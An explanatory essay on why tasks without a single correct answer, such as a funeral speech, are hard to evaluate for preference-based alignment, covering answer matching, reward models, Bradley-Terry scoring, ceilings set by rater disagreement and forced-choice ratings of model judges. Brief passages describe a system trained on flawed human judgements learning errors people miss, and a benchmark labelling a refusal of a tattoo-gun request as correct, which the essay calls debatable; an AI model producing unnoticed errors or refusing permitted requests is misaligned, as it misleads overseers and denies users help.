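# Why tasks without a well-defined ground truth are hard to evaluate for preference-based alignment methods

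## What does accuracy measure?

Preference-based alignment trains or steers an AI system using what people choose, or say they want, instead of correct answers. It played a central part in turning language models, which start out predicting the next word of a text, into assistants that follow instructions. The method matters most for requests that have no single correct response, such as writing, advice, and moral questions. Its success is also hardest to judge on these requests, because accuracy, the usual measure of success in machine learning, counts correct answers.

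One user asks how many rolls a baker has left after filling 12 trays with 8 rolls each and selling 71. The correct answer is 25. A woman whose father has died asks for a three-minute speech to read at his funeral. Her request has no single correct answer, although some speeches would plainly be better than others.

Open-ended requests like the speech, which many different outputs can fulfil well, are common. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had contractors sort the prompts that customers were sending. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. About 18% asked for classification or question answering, which are overrepresented in public test sets because they are easy to score automatically.

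### An answer and a rule for matching it

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where it means a measurement someone makes on the ground rather than an interpretation of data collected from a distance. In AI evaluation, it more loosely means the answer or label that an evaluation treats as correct. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, prefer a stricter definition, the true value of the concept a label is meant to capture, and note that this value may be unknown or contested. Researchers usually have only a stand-in for it, such as an expert's label. A reference answer is a stored answer that a person or program compares with a system's output. For the baker's problem, the reference answer is the string "25" in a file.

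Problems like the baker's fill GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The scoring is simple. In the version that *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes, a program picks out the last number in the system's output and gives a 1 if that number equals the stored answer and a 0 if it does not. The average of these ones and zeros over all the questions is the accuracy:

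accuracy = (number of outputs that match their reference answer) / (number of questions)

This figure is best called answer accuracy, to distinguish it from other figures also called accuracy. It requires a fixed answer for each question and a rule for deciding whether an output matches that answer. Neither is trivial to specify, even for easy questions.

Measured accuracy depends on the rule used to compare a reply with the reference answer. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) gives the example of a system that is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris", when the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris". The reply is wrong under a rule that requires identical strings, but right under one that only requires one string to contain the other. It scores 0.29 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, because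 it lacks five of the reference's six words. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a model gives a probability as 0.028672 and the checker rejects it because the reference is the equal fraction 448/15625. On the 500 mathematics problems in that test, the checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so the accuracy it reported was 10.4 percentage points too low.

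That pattern is typical. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on such programs, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics, but on average they recognise only 86% to 93% of the right ones, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. Four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten but equivalent answers. The reference can also be wrong. In one sample of questions to be turned into database queries, 62% had annotation errors.

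Engineers can fix this in several ways. They can accept a match with any answer on a list, as *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) does for two sets of trivia and search questions. They can test for mathematical equality instead of identical spelling, which is one of the scoring rules in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025). Or they can use a second language model to judge whether the output means the same as the reference, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) does. Each of these improves the scoring rule without changing the correct answer. We can tell that they are improvements because we can verify a match independently of the checker, for example by using arithmetic to determine whether 0.028672 equals 448/15625.

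If an evaluator stores a professional's version of the funeral speech as the reference answer, exact matching will give every system zero, because none will reproduce it word for word. Word overlap gives scores above zero, but it measures resemblance, so if the stored speech dwells on the father's garden, a moving speech about his years at sea will score badly. A list of acceptable answers would have to contain every good speech that anyone could write about him. Worse, when the checker rejects a speech, no calculation can show that the rejection was wrong. Somebody has to read the speech and judge it. So a reference answer can exist where there is no ground truth, and nobody can tell this from the score alone.

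People make the answer key for both the baker's problem and the speech, but the two tasks still differ. Once someone has worded the baker's problem, everyone who can multiply and subtract arrives at 25, whereas no rewording of the daughter's request, however detailed, would lead all good writers to the same text. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that people construct ground truth in general. In one of their examples, investigators trained a classifier to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. When they reassigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes and trained again, accuracy rose to 92%. Which key is right depends on what the map is for, and this is a good reason to distrust an accuracy figure that comes without an account of how people made the labels.

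### Training on comparisons

People can say which of two speeches they like better even when nobody can write down the right one. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on these methods, Lambert calls preferences "what we reach for when there is no right answer" and gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also note a practical advantage in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, which is that comparing two candidate responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch.

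The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and InstructGPT is the textbook example. OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write good responses to prompts and trained a language model to imitate those responses. The model then produced four to nine outputs for each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same request and a label recording which one the rater preferred. For the funeral, draft A of the eulogy might open with the father teaching his daughter to drive and draft B with a list of his virtues, and the rater might prefer A.

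The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data "are not ground truth in the same way" as the labels of a mathematics dataset, such as the "25" in the answer file. Raters follow instructions and work under time pressure, two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

The developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a request and an output and returns a single number, the score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If output A has the score a and output B has the score b, then

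P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference a − b. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, 2 about 88%, and 3 about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. When the model scores draft A one point above draft B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the next adjustment moves the two scores towards the rater's order.

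As Liu and colleagues stress, the formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both drafts' scores leaves every predicted choice the same. Because raters only compare outputs for the same request, adding 100 to the scores of all funeral speeches and nothing to those of wedding toasts would fit the data just as well. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that a speech is good, and no score marks the point at which a speech becomes correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, accordingly recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen, on how well its predicted probabilities match actual choices, and on its effects in use, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

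The last step is reinforcement learning. The system writes outputs for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A penalty keeps the system close to the model it started from, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their models to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers.

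*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that does not use a separate reward model. The method scores an output by how much training has raised the probability the language model gives it, relative to the starting model. Developers can then fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the preference pairs by adjusting the language model directly, without reinforcement learning.

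Both methods usually pool the choices of many raters, none of whom knew the dead man. Preference elicitation adds a way to find out what one person wants, through questions, examples or comparisons. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview people for five minutes about topics such as which articles they like to read or when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. A system that worked this way would ask the daughter whether she wants the mourners to laugh.

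### One word for three quantities

Researchers use the word "accuracy" for the results of all this work, and they mean at least three things by it. Answer accuracy is the share of outputs that match a correct answer. The second quantity, preference accuracy, is the share of preference pairs on which a model favours the output that the label favours:

preference accuracy = (number of pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score) / (number of pairs)

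Random guessing would predict the human choice in 50% of pairs. The InstructGPT reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose other choices were in their training data, and 69.6% of choices by contractors whose choices were not. In *DualEval* (2026), the better of two reward models predicted the human choice in 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs and 74.2% of 376 general pairs. Those figures cover only pairs with a clear human winner, so they do not measure how the models handle two drafts that a reader finds equally good.

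The gap between mathematics and general requests is probably related to the labels. In a mathematics pair, one output is often wrong, so the label has a ground truth. Lambert notes that developers can even build such pairs without a rater, by labelling a correct solution as preferred to an incorrect one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test for reward models, similarly sets one correct response against three incorrect ones in each mathematics item, so guessing yields 25%. The paper's comparison of existing tests separates those that check for correctness from those that check for agreement with people or with a model judge, a language model that does the rating in a person's place. A score of 80% shows that a reward model can recognise correct answers if the test is of the first kind, and that it can predict what raters like if the test is of the second.

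Even with the same labels, accuracy depends on whether it is computed from a reward model's scores or a language model's probabilities. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a finished language model gave the preferred output a higher probability than the rejected one, which they call ranking accuracy. For most of the preference-trained models they tested, it was below 60% on common datasets. They do not propose it as a measure of quality, and text length is a good reason not to use it as one. A longer text tends to have a lower probability simply because it has more words, yet raters often prefer it. Models trained by direct preference optimisation also have a "reward accuracy", the share of pairs in which training raised the preferred output's probability by a larger factor than the rejected output's.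 The same model can have high reward accuracy and low ranking accuracy.

The remaining quantity is how well a model predicts one user's decisions. After the interviews, Li and colleagues gave each participant and the model the same new cases and measured how closely their independent decisions agreed. The participant's own decisions served as the correct answers. Li and colleagues treat recommending articles to Pat and recommending them to Avery as different tasks, so a model that is right about Pat may be wrong about Avery without contradiction.

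For the baker's problem, answer accuracy is the only one of the three measures that doesn't require asking anyone's opinion, because the answer, 25, follows from the wording. Preferences about worked solutions would have to be collected from raters, who might well favour a clear explanation that ends in 35 over a muddled one that ends in 25. For the speech, answer accuracy is undefined because there is no correct output to match. The other two measures can be used once raters pick between drafts or the daughter says which one she would read aloud. These two can disagree, since a reward model could predict most raters' choices correctly and still always favour the draft that the daughter would never read.

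Parts of her request do have a ground truth. A program can check that the speech contains her father's name and is short enough to deliver in three minutes. An evaluator could report answer accuracy on those points alone, but a terrible speech could still get a perfect score.

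## In what ways can a task lack a ground truth?

Writing a funeral speech has no single correct answer, and neither does naming a colour of the rainbow. An evaluator can list every correct colour in an answer key, but a longer key wouldn't help with the speech. Researchers often put both kinds of task in one category. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), which sorts work tasks into simple and complex ones, uses a single yes-or-no criterion for subjective standards, tasks with several valid approaches, and work whose end nobody can define beforehand. That may be enough to classify jobs, but it is too coarse to decide how to score an AI system.

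A task can lack a ground truth in at least five ways. In each case, it helps to ask whether more raters, better experts or a clearer question would supply one. If more raters or better experts would, the answer existed but the evaluator didn't know it. Clarifying the question is a less reliable test, because it sometimes brings out what the person meant and sometimes replaces the request with an easier one.

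### Several answers are equally right

"Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven correct answers on the usual count. If the answer key contains only "red", a system that replies "green" is marked wrong, and its accuracy depends on guessing which colour is in the key. The fix is to store a set of accepted answers and count a match with any of them as correct.

A question with several correct answers has a ground truth even if its answer key omits some of them. If a list of colors lacks indigo, another rater might notice, and adding it doesn't require a panel of experts. Rewording the question also works. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) started from questions with several correct answers, such as one about the two main factions in the English Civil War. They wrote one version that asks for either faction and accepts both, and another that only one of the answers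 fits.

Reward models need a different rule, because they score every answer instead of picking one. RewardBench 2 has a subset for this called Ties, with 102 prompts that Malik and colleagues wrote by hand with some help from AI models. In the rest of the benchmark, a model must score the one correct response above the three others. That rule doesn't suit the rainbow question, where scoring green above red is not a mistake. The Ties score combines two conditions in a weighted total. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers.

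Suppose a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.6, violet 4.2 and brown 1.0. It meets both conditions, because the right answers are within 0.8 of each other and the lowest of them is 3.2 above brown. Another model gives red 6, green 5, violet 2 and brown 1. The right answers still score above brown, but red is 4 points above violet and violet is only 1 point above brown. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores predict that 98% of raters would choose red over violet and only 73% would choose violet over brown. Training a system on them would teach it to answer "red" every time. Malik and colleagues included the second condition so that training would push more strongly towards correct answers than towards less variety among them.

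The 21 leading models listed in 2025 scored between 67 and 91 on Ties. The model with the best average on the whole benchmark scored 81, more than nine points below the best Ties score. Training data made a large difference. Reward models built on the same small language model scored 56 and 62 when each was trained on a different collection of preference pairs, and 88 when trained on both collections.

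The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 does not fit an ordinary accuracy comparison. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), a model judge rates four responses from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counts as an error. This rule makes sense when only one response is right, but if the prompt asked for a color of the rainbow, it would penalize the judge for giving equally correct answers the same top score. The paper leaves the subset out, as does *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

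An evaluator can sometimes check answers without a list of all the correct ones. Nobody could list every program that sorts a column of numbers, but a short test can check whether a given program does. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on his experience with Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. If an instruction allows several reasonable approaches, he writes, either the checking program has to accept them all or the task author has to tighten the instruction. Task authors often build the checker around their own solution, which makes it reject other valid ones. They may discover those other solutions only by watching what the agents try.

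A bedtime story about a lighthouse, like the funeral speech, has too many good versions to list, and no test can replace a reader. There is also no point at which a dull story becomes a wrong one. Two careful readers could disagree about which stories are acceptable, even though they would agree that brown is not a color of the rainbow.

### The right answer depends on who asks

A task can lack a single correct answer because the best answer depends on the user. Suppose a news app has to recommend either a long article on Roman concrete or a report on last night's football. Pat would enjoy the first and Avery the second, so an answer key that listed only one article would mark a good recommendation for one of them as wrong.

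Polling more readers doesn't solve this. If 700 out of 1,000 prefer the football article, a system that recommends it to everyone will be right 70% of the time and wrong for every reader like Pat. An experienced editor could say which article is better written, but the app has to recommend the one each reader would prefer.

The original question didn't name a reader, and naming one solves most of the problem. Pat can answer "Which of these would Pat rather read?" Goloburda and colleagues tested a similar gap by writing a third version of each of their questions that left out a key detail, so that nobody could answer it without asking for more information. They counted a request for clarification as correct and a definite answer as incorrect. An evaluator could score the news app the same way, by giving it credit for asking new readers about their interests before recommending anything.

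But Pat's answer is a weaker ground truth than the baker's 25. Pat may not know it until reading both articles, and may choose differently tomorrow.

### People hold different standards

Pat and Avery can like different articles without contradicting each other. They do contradict each other if Pat says the voting age should be 16 and Avery says it should not, yet neither may have any of the facts wrong. Pat may think people should have a say in decisions that will affect them for decades, while Avery puts more weight on experience. If the answer key marks "yes" as correct, a system's accuracy on this question shows whether its answer matches the political view of whoever wrote the key.

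If Pat and Avery disagree about whether to lower the voting age to 16, a survey would establish what share of the population agrees with Pat. That is a good ground truth for a question about public opinion, but a 60% majority against Avery doesn't give Avery a reason to give way. A clearer question can separate out the factual parts, such as whether 16-year-olds would turn out to vote, but Pat and Avery could agree on all of these and still disagree about the voting age. Constitutional lawyers know more about how such reforms have gone elsewhere, but this doesn't give them authority over which considerations matter most.

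Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, the question about the voting age may have a correct answer that we don't know how to verify, and if they are wrong, it may not have one. An evaluator doesn't need to settle the dispute, because either way there is no answer key that Pat and Avery would both accept.

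Test builders can try to avoid such questions. Malik and colleagues wanted the safety part of RewardBench 2 to be free of opinion on debatable points, so they left out subjective and underspecified requests. They didn't entirely succeed. One of their published examples is a request for instructions for building a homemade tattoo gun, and the response labelled correct is a refusal. Someone who thinks adults may take that kind of risk with their own skin would label the refusal incorrect.

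### The criterion is vague

A task can lack a ground truth because the request is underspecified, even if no two people disagree about it. For example, a user who pastes in a report and writes "make it engaging" may not have decided what "engaging" means. One rewrite might use shorter sentences and another might open with an anecdote. Neither can be scored for accuracy, because nobody has said what an output would have to match.

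Bercovich tells people who write benchmark tasks to reject requests like "make this game more fun" because grading them is subjective. He also offers a rough test of whether a task is well specified. If two experts each write a checking program from a complete description, anything that passes one program will also pass the other. For the report, one expert might count the readers who reach the last page and the other might count those who forward it to a colleague. A rewrite could easily pass one check and fail the other.

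Even a request that looks precise can leave some cases undecided. *RubricCraft* (2026), a paper on lists of scoring criteria, gives an invented example in which a user wants a column of totals on one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the other sheets. One attempt gets the totals right but also restyles a header on another sheet. Judges applying the criterion that no other sheet is modified would disagree on whether this attempt passes, so the verdict depends on who is judging.

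A task can also have two clear criteria whose relative importance is unclear. RewardBench 2 includes prompts with an added constraint, such as answering without the letter u. Malik and colleagues could not say in advance whether a poor response that obeys the constraint is better than a good one that breaks it. They avoided this problem by taking all four responses to a prompt from the same language model, so that their quality would be roughly equal.

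Of the three remedies, a clearer question helps most. The workbook's owner can settle whether formatting counts as a change. The user who wants an engaging report can say that more readers should finish it, and then anyone can count them. But this request is narrower than the original, and cutting the report to one page might satisfy it. More raters would show how people on average use the word "engaging", which is more useful if the report is for the general public than if it is for the user's boss. An experienced editor can suggest what the user might mean, but only the user can confirm it.

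### Nobody available can check the answer

In 1880, most physicists would have said that light needs a medium to travel through. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses this medium, the luminiferous aether, as an example of how expert judgement can go wrong. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. An evaluator who wrote an answer key in 1880 would have recorded that light needs a medium and marked the better answer as wrong.

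Unlike the question about engaging reports, this one was already clear and had a correct answer. A system's accuracy on a hundred such questions would have been a definite number, but nobody could have calculated it. More raters would have made things worse, because a thousand physicists trained on the same theory would have agreed, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Even better experts would have needed an experiment that nobody had done yet. The question lacked a ground truth only in the sense that nobody knew the answer until the evidence came in.

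How long a task lacks a ground truth depends on the field. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists can usually test their hypotheses and correct their errors, whereas psychologists have more difficulty verifying a hypothesis with confidence. For conceptual research, there may be no experiment to run. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, worries that "humans think about it" is a comparatively weak way to evaluate such work. Sometimes an experiment is possible but too dangerous, as when the only sure way to learn whether an AI system would cause serious harm is to put it in a position to do so.

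Sometimes there are also people who could check an answer, but the evaluator doesn't have access to them. For example, a specialist can often tell whether a diagnosis is right when the patient can't. These experts can supply a ground truth if the evaluator has the budget to pay them.

### One request can combine several cases

The daughter's request for a funeral speech can involve all five cases. Many different speeches would serve her well. The best one for her would be wrong for another family. Her brother thinks a funeral without a prayer is disrespectful, and she thinks including one would be hypocritical. She wants the speech to be moving but hasn't said what would make it so. She also wants it to tell how her father once pulled a shipmate out of the sea. Whether he did is a matter of fact, but no one who was there is alive to confirm it.

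If a rater prefers draft A to draft B, the preference label doesn't show which of these considerations decided the choice. The remedies also work better for some considerations than for others. Talking with the daughter would reveal what she finds moving, but it wouldn't persuade her brother or establish what happened at sea.

Automatic measures of confidence can also mistake a question with several right answers for one the model can't answer. A language model asked several times for an animal that lives in the desert may reply "camel", then "scorpion", then "fennec fox". A method that treats disagreement between replies as a sign of doubt will conclude that the model doesn't know, although all three answers are right. Goloburda and colleagues tested 16 methods of estimating confidence on five language models, using 539 questions in three versions each. They scored each method on how well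 it ranked answers by quality, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. All 16 methods scored lower on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. The best method on single-answer questions fell from an average of 0.64 to 0.39, and a method that has the model state its own confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. Unstable replies are therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't know an answer, and the evaluator has to look at the question to find out why they vary.

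### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

AI safety researchers often use a simpler division between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues credit to the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2024). A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success. People can verify the result, and experts reliably agree on which answers are correct. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies or identifying the objects in a picture, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. These are the ends of a spectrum, and a task that looks crisp can contain many fuzzy decisions. For instance, an AI agent that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

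The definition of a crisp task thus has two parts, agreement among experts and the possibility of checking. The five cases show that these can come apart:

| Task | Do experts agree? | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|
| Name a colour of the rainbow | Yes | Yes, against a list |
| Choose an article for Pat | Expertise is beside the point | Yes, by asking Pat |
| Decide whether the voting age should be 16 | No | No |
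| Make a report engaging | Only after someone fixes the criterion | Only after someone fixes the criterion |
| Decide in 1880 whether light needs a medium | Yes, on the wrong answer | No |
| Say whether a picture contains a bus | Yes | Yes, by looking |

The rainbow question is crisp even though it has seven correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues count the bus as fuzzy because it is hard to specify exactly what makes a picture one of a bus, but the task still has a ground truth, since people agree on the label and an evaluator can compute answer accuracy from it. The division between crisp and fuzzy tasks fits the voting age and the engaging report well, but it fits Pat's article badly because no expert's agreement matters there.

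Bowkis and colleagues make a further distinction that is needed for the question about light. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise if human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. The bus example is easy to supervise, but many research questions are hard. This matters for their argument about using AI to automate alignment research, because a system trained on flawed judgements will learn to produce errors that people don't notice.

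They also say writing is easy to supervise because people can give a reliable training signal for it. This seems right for clumsy sentences but doubtful for the funeral speech. A rater who never met the father can tell whether a draft is fluent, but not whether it makes him sound like somebody else.

*Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "fuzzy" more broadly, for any task that is hard to evaluate, and argues that existing benchmarks contain too few such tasks. Griffin (2026), in *Automating Alignment May Be Harder Than Automating Capabilities*, suggests that part of what makes a task fuzzy may be the lack of a reasonably safe way to learn from outcomes. Under the broader usage, the engaging report and the question about light are both fuzzy, even though the user could clarify the request for the report in a sentence and physicists needed decades to resolve the question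 about light.

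## How accurate can a method be when people disagree?

Two people who compare the same drafts of a funeral speech may well choose differently, and no model can then match both of them. The highest preference accuracy a model can reach therefore depends on how the raters split and on how the evaluator turns their choices into labels.

### The best possible score

Suppose an evaluator has many pairs of drafts. In half of the pairs, one draft is full of clichés and 95% of raters prefer the other. In the remaining pairs both drafts are decent, and raters split 60 to 40. For each pair, the evaluator asks one rater at random and stores that choice as the label. A model that has no information about the rater can do no better than to name the draft that most people prefer. It will match the label 95% of the time on the lopsided pairs and 60% of the time on the close ones, which averages 77.5%. More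 generally, if p is the share of raters who prefer the first draft in a pair, then

ceiling = average over all pairs of the larger of p and 1 − p

Only information about the individual rater could raise this figure. For example, if a model's input identified the next rater as the dead man's religious son, the model could predict that he would choose the draft with a prayer.

The evaluator can also raise the ceiling by asking more people. If three raters vote on each pair, the chance that at least two of them side with the majority of all raters is 3m² − 2m³, where m is the majority's share. That chance is 99.3% on the lopsided pairs and 64.8% on the close ones, or about 82% overall. With 101 raters per pair, it would be about 99% overall. The ceiling rises without any change to the model because the labels become a better estimate of what most people prefer. As a result, the labels almost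 never reflect the preference of the 40% who like the other draft in the close pairs.

Researchers often compare a model's score with how often people agree with each other. If a random rater chooses the first draft with probability p, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². On these pairs, they agree only 71.25% of the time.

| Comparison | 95–5 pairs | 60–40 pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
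| Majority's choice against one random rater | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Majority's choice against the vote of three raters | 99.3% | 64.8% | 82% |
| One random rater against another | 90.5% | 52% | 71.25% |

A model that always predicts the majority's choice therefore scores more than six points above the rate at which raters agree with each other. It can do this without judging quality any better than they do, because individual raters sometimes side with the minority, which makes them less likely to match another rater.

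Even a mediocre predictor can beat the human agreement rate of 71.25%. A predictor that picks the more popular draft in every lopsided pair, but the less popular one in 35% of close pairs, still matches a random rater 74% of the time. So a model that scores above human agreement may predict popular choices more consistently than any one person without judging speeches better. A rater who has spoken at several funerals might have good reasons for choosing the less popular draft, and every such choice lowers the human agreement rate.

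For the same reason, a preference accuracy means little without knowing how the raters split. If they split as in this example, the InstructGPT reward models' 72% would be close to the best possible score, but if nearly all raters agreed, it would be poor. An evaluator who drops the pairs on which raters were closely split raises the best possible score to 95% without changing the model.

### Agreement between people as a limit

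*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared people with an automatic classifier on tweets in 13 languages. Its main hypothesis was that the agreement between people approximates an upper bound on the classifier's performance. In Albanian and Spanish, the classifier barely beat chance but came very close to the agreement between the people who had labelled the tweets. This suggests that a better classifier may not help when the labels are poor.

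The rate at which raters agree with each other is not a strict limit on a model's accuracy. In a large set of simulations, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*) found that a model could agree with a rater more often than two raters agreed with each other, especially when the raters were noisy and followed different rules. They also cite Boguslav and Cohen (2017), who showed that many real systems exceed the supposed limit.

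The choice of raters can also raise the maximum accuracy a method can reach. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal. In earlier work, experts had agreed on 82% to 88% of such recordings. That range did not limit the models' accuracy on a collection called TUAB, because a single team had labelled it and a model can learn to copy one team's judgement. Another team might still disagree with the model's labels. The paper therefore recommends collecting judgements from a more diverse range of experts, or data on what later happened to the patients.

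A diagnosis can be wrong even if every expert agrees with it, which is why what happened to the patients matters. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) deals with tasks like this, where a true answer exists but the evaluator can't observe it. It treats accuracy against pooled human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. The intuition is that a model is marked wrong whenever it is right and the raters are wrong. But this only works if the model doesn't share the raters' mistakes. A perfect copy of the raters would score 100% against them however often they were wrong. The funeral speech has no hidden true answer for the labels to approximate, so the argument gives no reason to think that a model with 74% accuracy is better than that.

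### Raters who would accept either answer

So far, every rater has had a definite preference, but in practice some would accept either option. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) trace this to tasks that can be interpreted in more than one way or whose criterion is vague, as in the request for an engaging report.

Suppose one draft of the funeral speech contains a joke about the father's cooking, and an evaluator asks 100 people whether the joke is respectful. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 40 think either answer is. The answers a rater considers reasonable are that rater's response set. Most rating tasks record only a forced choice, in which each rater must pick one option, so the 40 people who consider both answers reasonable have to choose between them.

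If q is the share of those 40 who pick "yes", then

share of "yes" ratings = 0.30 + 0.40 × q

If a quarter of them pick "yes", it gets 40% of the ratings and the majority label is "no", but if three quarters do, it gets 60% and the label becomes "yes". This can happen without anyone changing their mind about the joke. A habit such as giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt, or a slightly different wording of the question, could be enough to cause it.

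Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, turned this into a general model of ratings. It separates real differences between people from slips of attention and from the effects of forced choice:

observed ratings = F × (E × θ)

Here θ lists the share of people who, on careful reflection, would hold each response set. For the joke, the shares are 30% only yes, 30% only no and 40% both. E is a table of error rates, which are the probabilities that someone who holds one response set reports another. F is a table of the probabilities that someone picks each option from the set they reported. The model makes the simplifying assumption that both tables are the same for all raters, although some people are more careless than others.

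Suppose one rater in ten mistakenly reports one of the other two response sets, each equally often. The reported shares become 30.5%, 30.5% and 39%. If a quarter of the undecided pick "yes", the final figure is 40.25% instead of 40%. Errors spread evenly barely change the result here, whereas the way undecided people choose can move it by 20 points. Errors that mostly went in one direction would distort the result more.

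An evaluator cannot recover people's response sets from their forced choices. A result of 60 to 40 could come from the 100 people just described, or from 60 who accept only "yes" and 40 who accept only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, the ratings determine the response sets only if each possible response set has its own option. Adding an "either is reasonable" option would meet this condition for the joke, as would a "both are equally good" button for a pair of drafts.

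The missing button also makes people look more divided than they are. When raters split 60 to 40, two chosen at random give opposite answers 48% of the time. But if that split came from the group with 40 undecided people, only 18% of pairs would have no answer that both could accept.

### Choosing a model judge on toxic comments

Guerdan and colleagues studied how forced choice affects the selection of model judges. Researchers usually collect human ratings, reduce them to one majority label per item, and keep the judge that matches the most labels. This can go wrong when people and the judge resolve doubtful cases differently. If undecided people usually say "no" about the joke and a model judge usually says "yes", the judge counts as wrong, even though 70 of the 100 people would accept its answer. Model judges also have their own biases.

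They first simulated raters and judges, which let them set the response sets themselves. Deciding whether to allow or suppress an output from a single rating contradicted the decision of the whole simulated population on 30% of items. Going from one rating per item to three improved the selection of judges more than any other change they tried. When the form covered every response set, one rating per item led to judges as good as those selected with three ratings on an incomplete form. Rater error, even at a rate of 30%, affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did. This is partly because the simulated judges made no such errors, so rater errors lowered the scores of good and bad judges alike and had a limited effect on their order.

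A test with real ratings used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The comments stood in for outputs from another AI system, and the task was to decide which ones to suppress. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. The five model judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, Mistral Small and Mistral Large, all of which are now old.

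Civil Comments contains only forced choices, with one category for "not toxic" and "hard to say" together. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many people in that category would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. They called this share β and tried values from 0 to 0.4. Matching the majority label selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet every time, because changing β does not change the forced choices. The agreement between the judges' decisions and the human ones changed a great deal:

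| Assumed β | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The headline result, that the usual method can select a judge 34% worse than the best one, comes from the row for β = 0.3, where 0.55 is 34.5% below 0.84. When β was 0.2 or less, the usual method picked the best judge. The result therefore depends on β, which nobody measured in people. Guerdan and colleagues support the result by calculating β for the judges themselves. The two judges that matched human ratings most closely had values of 0.32 and 0.44, but the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and these values don't show how people would have answered.

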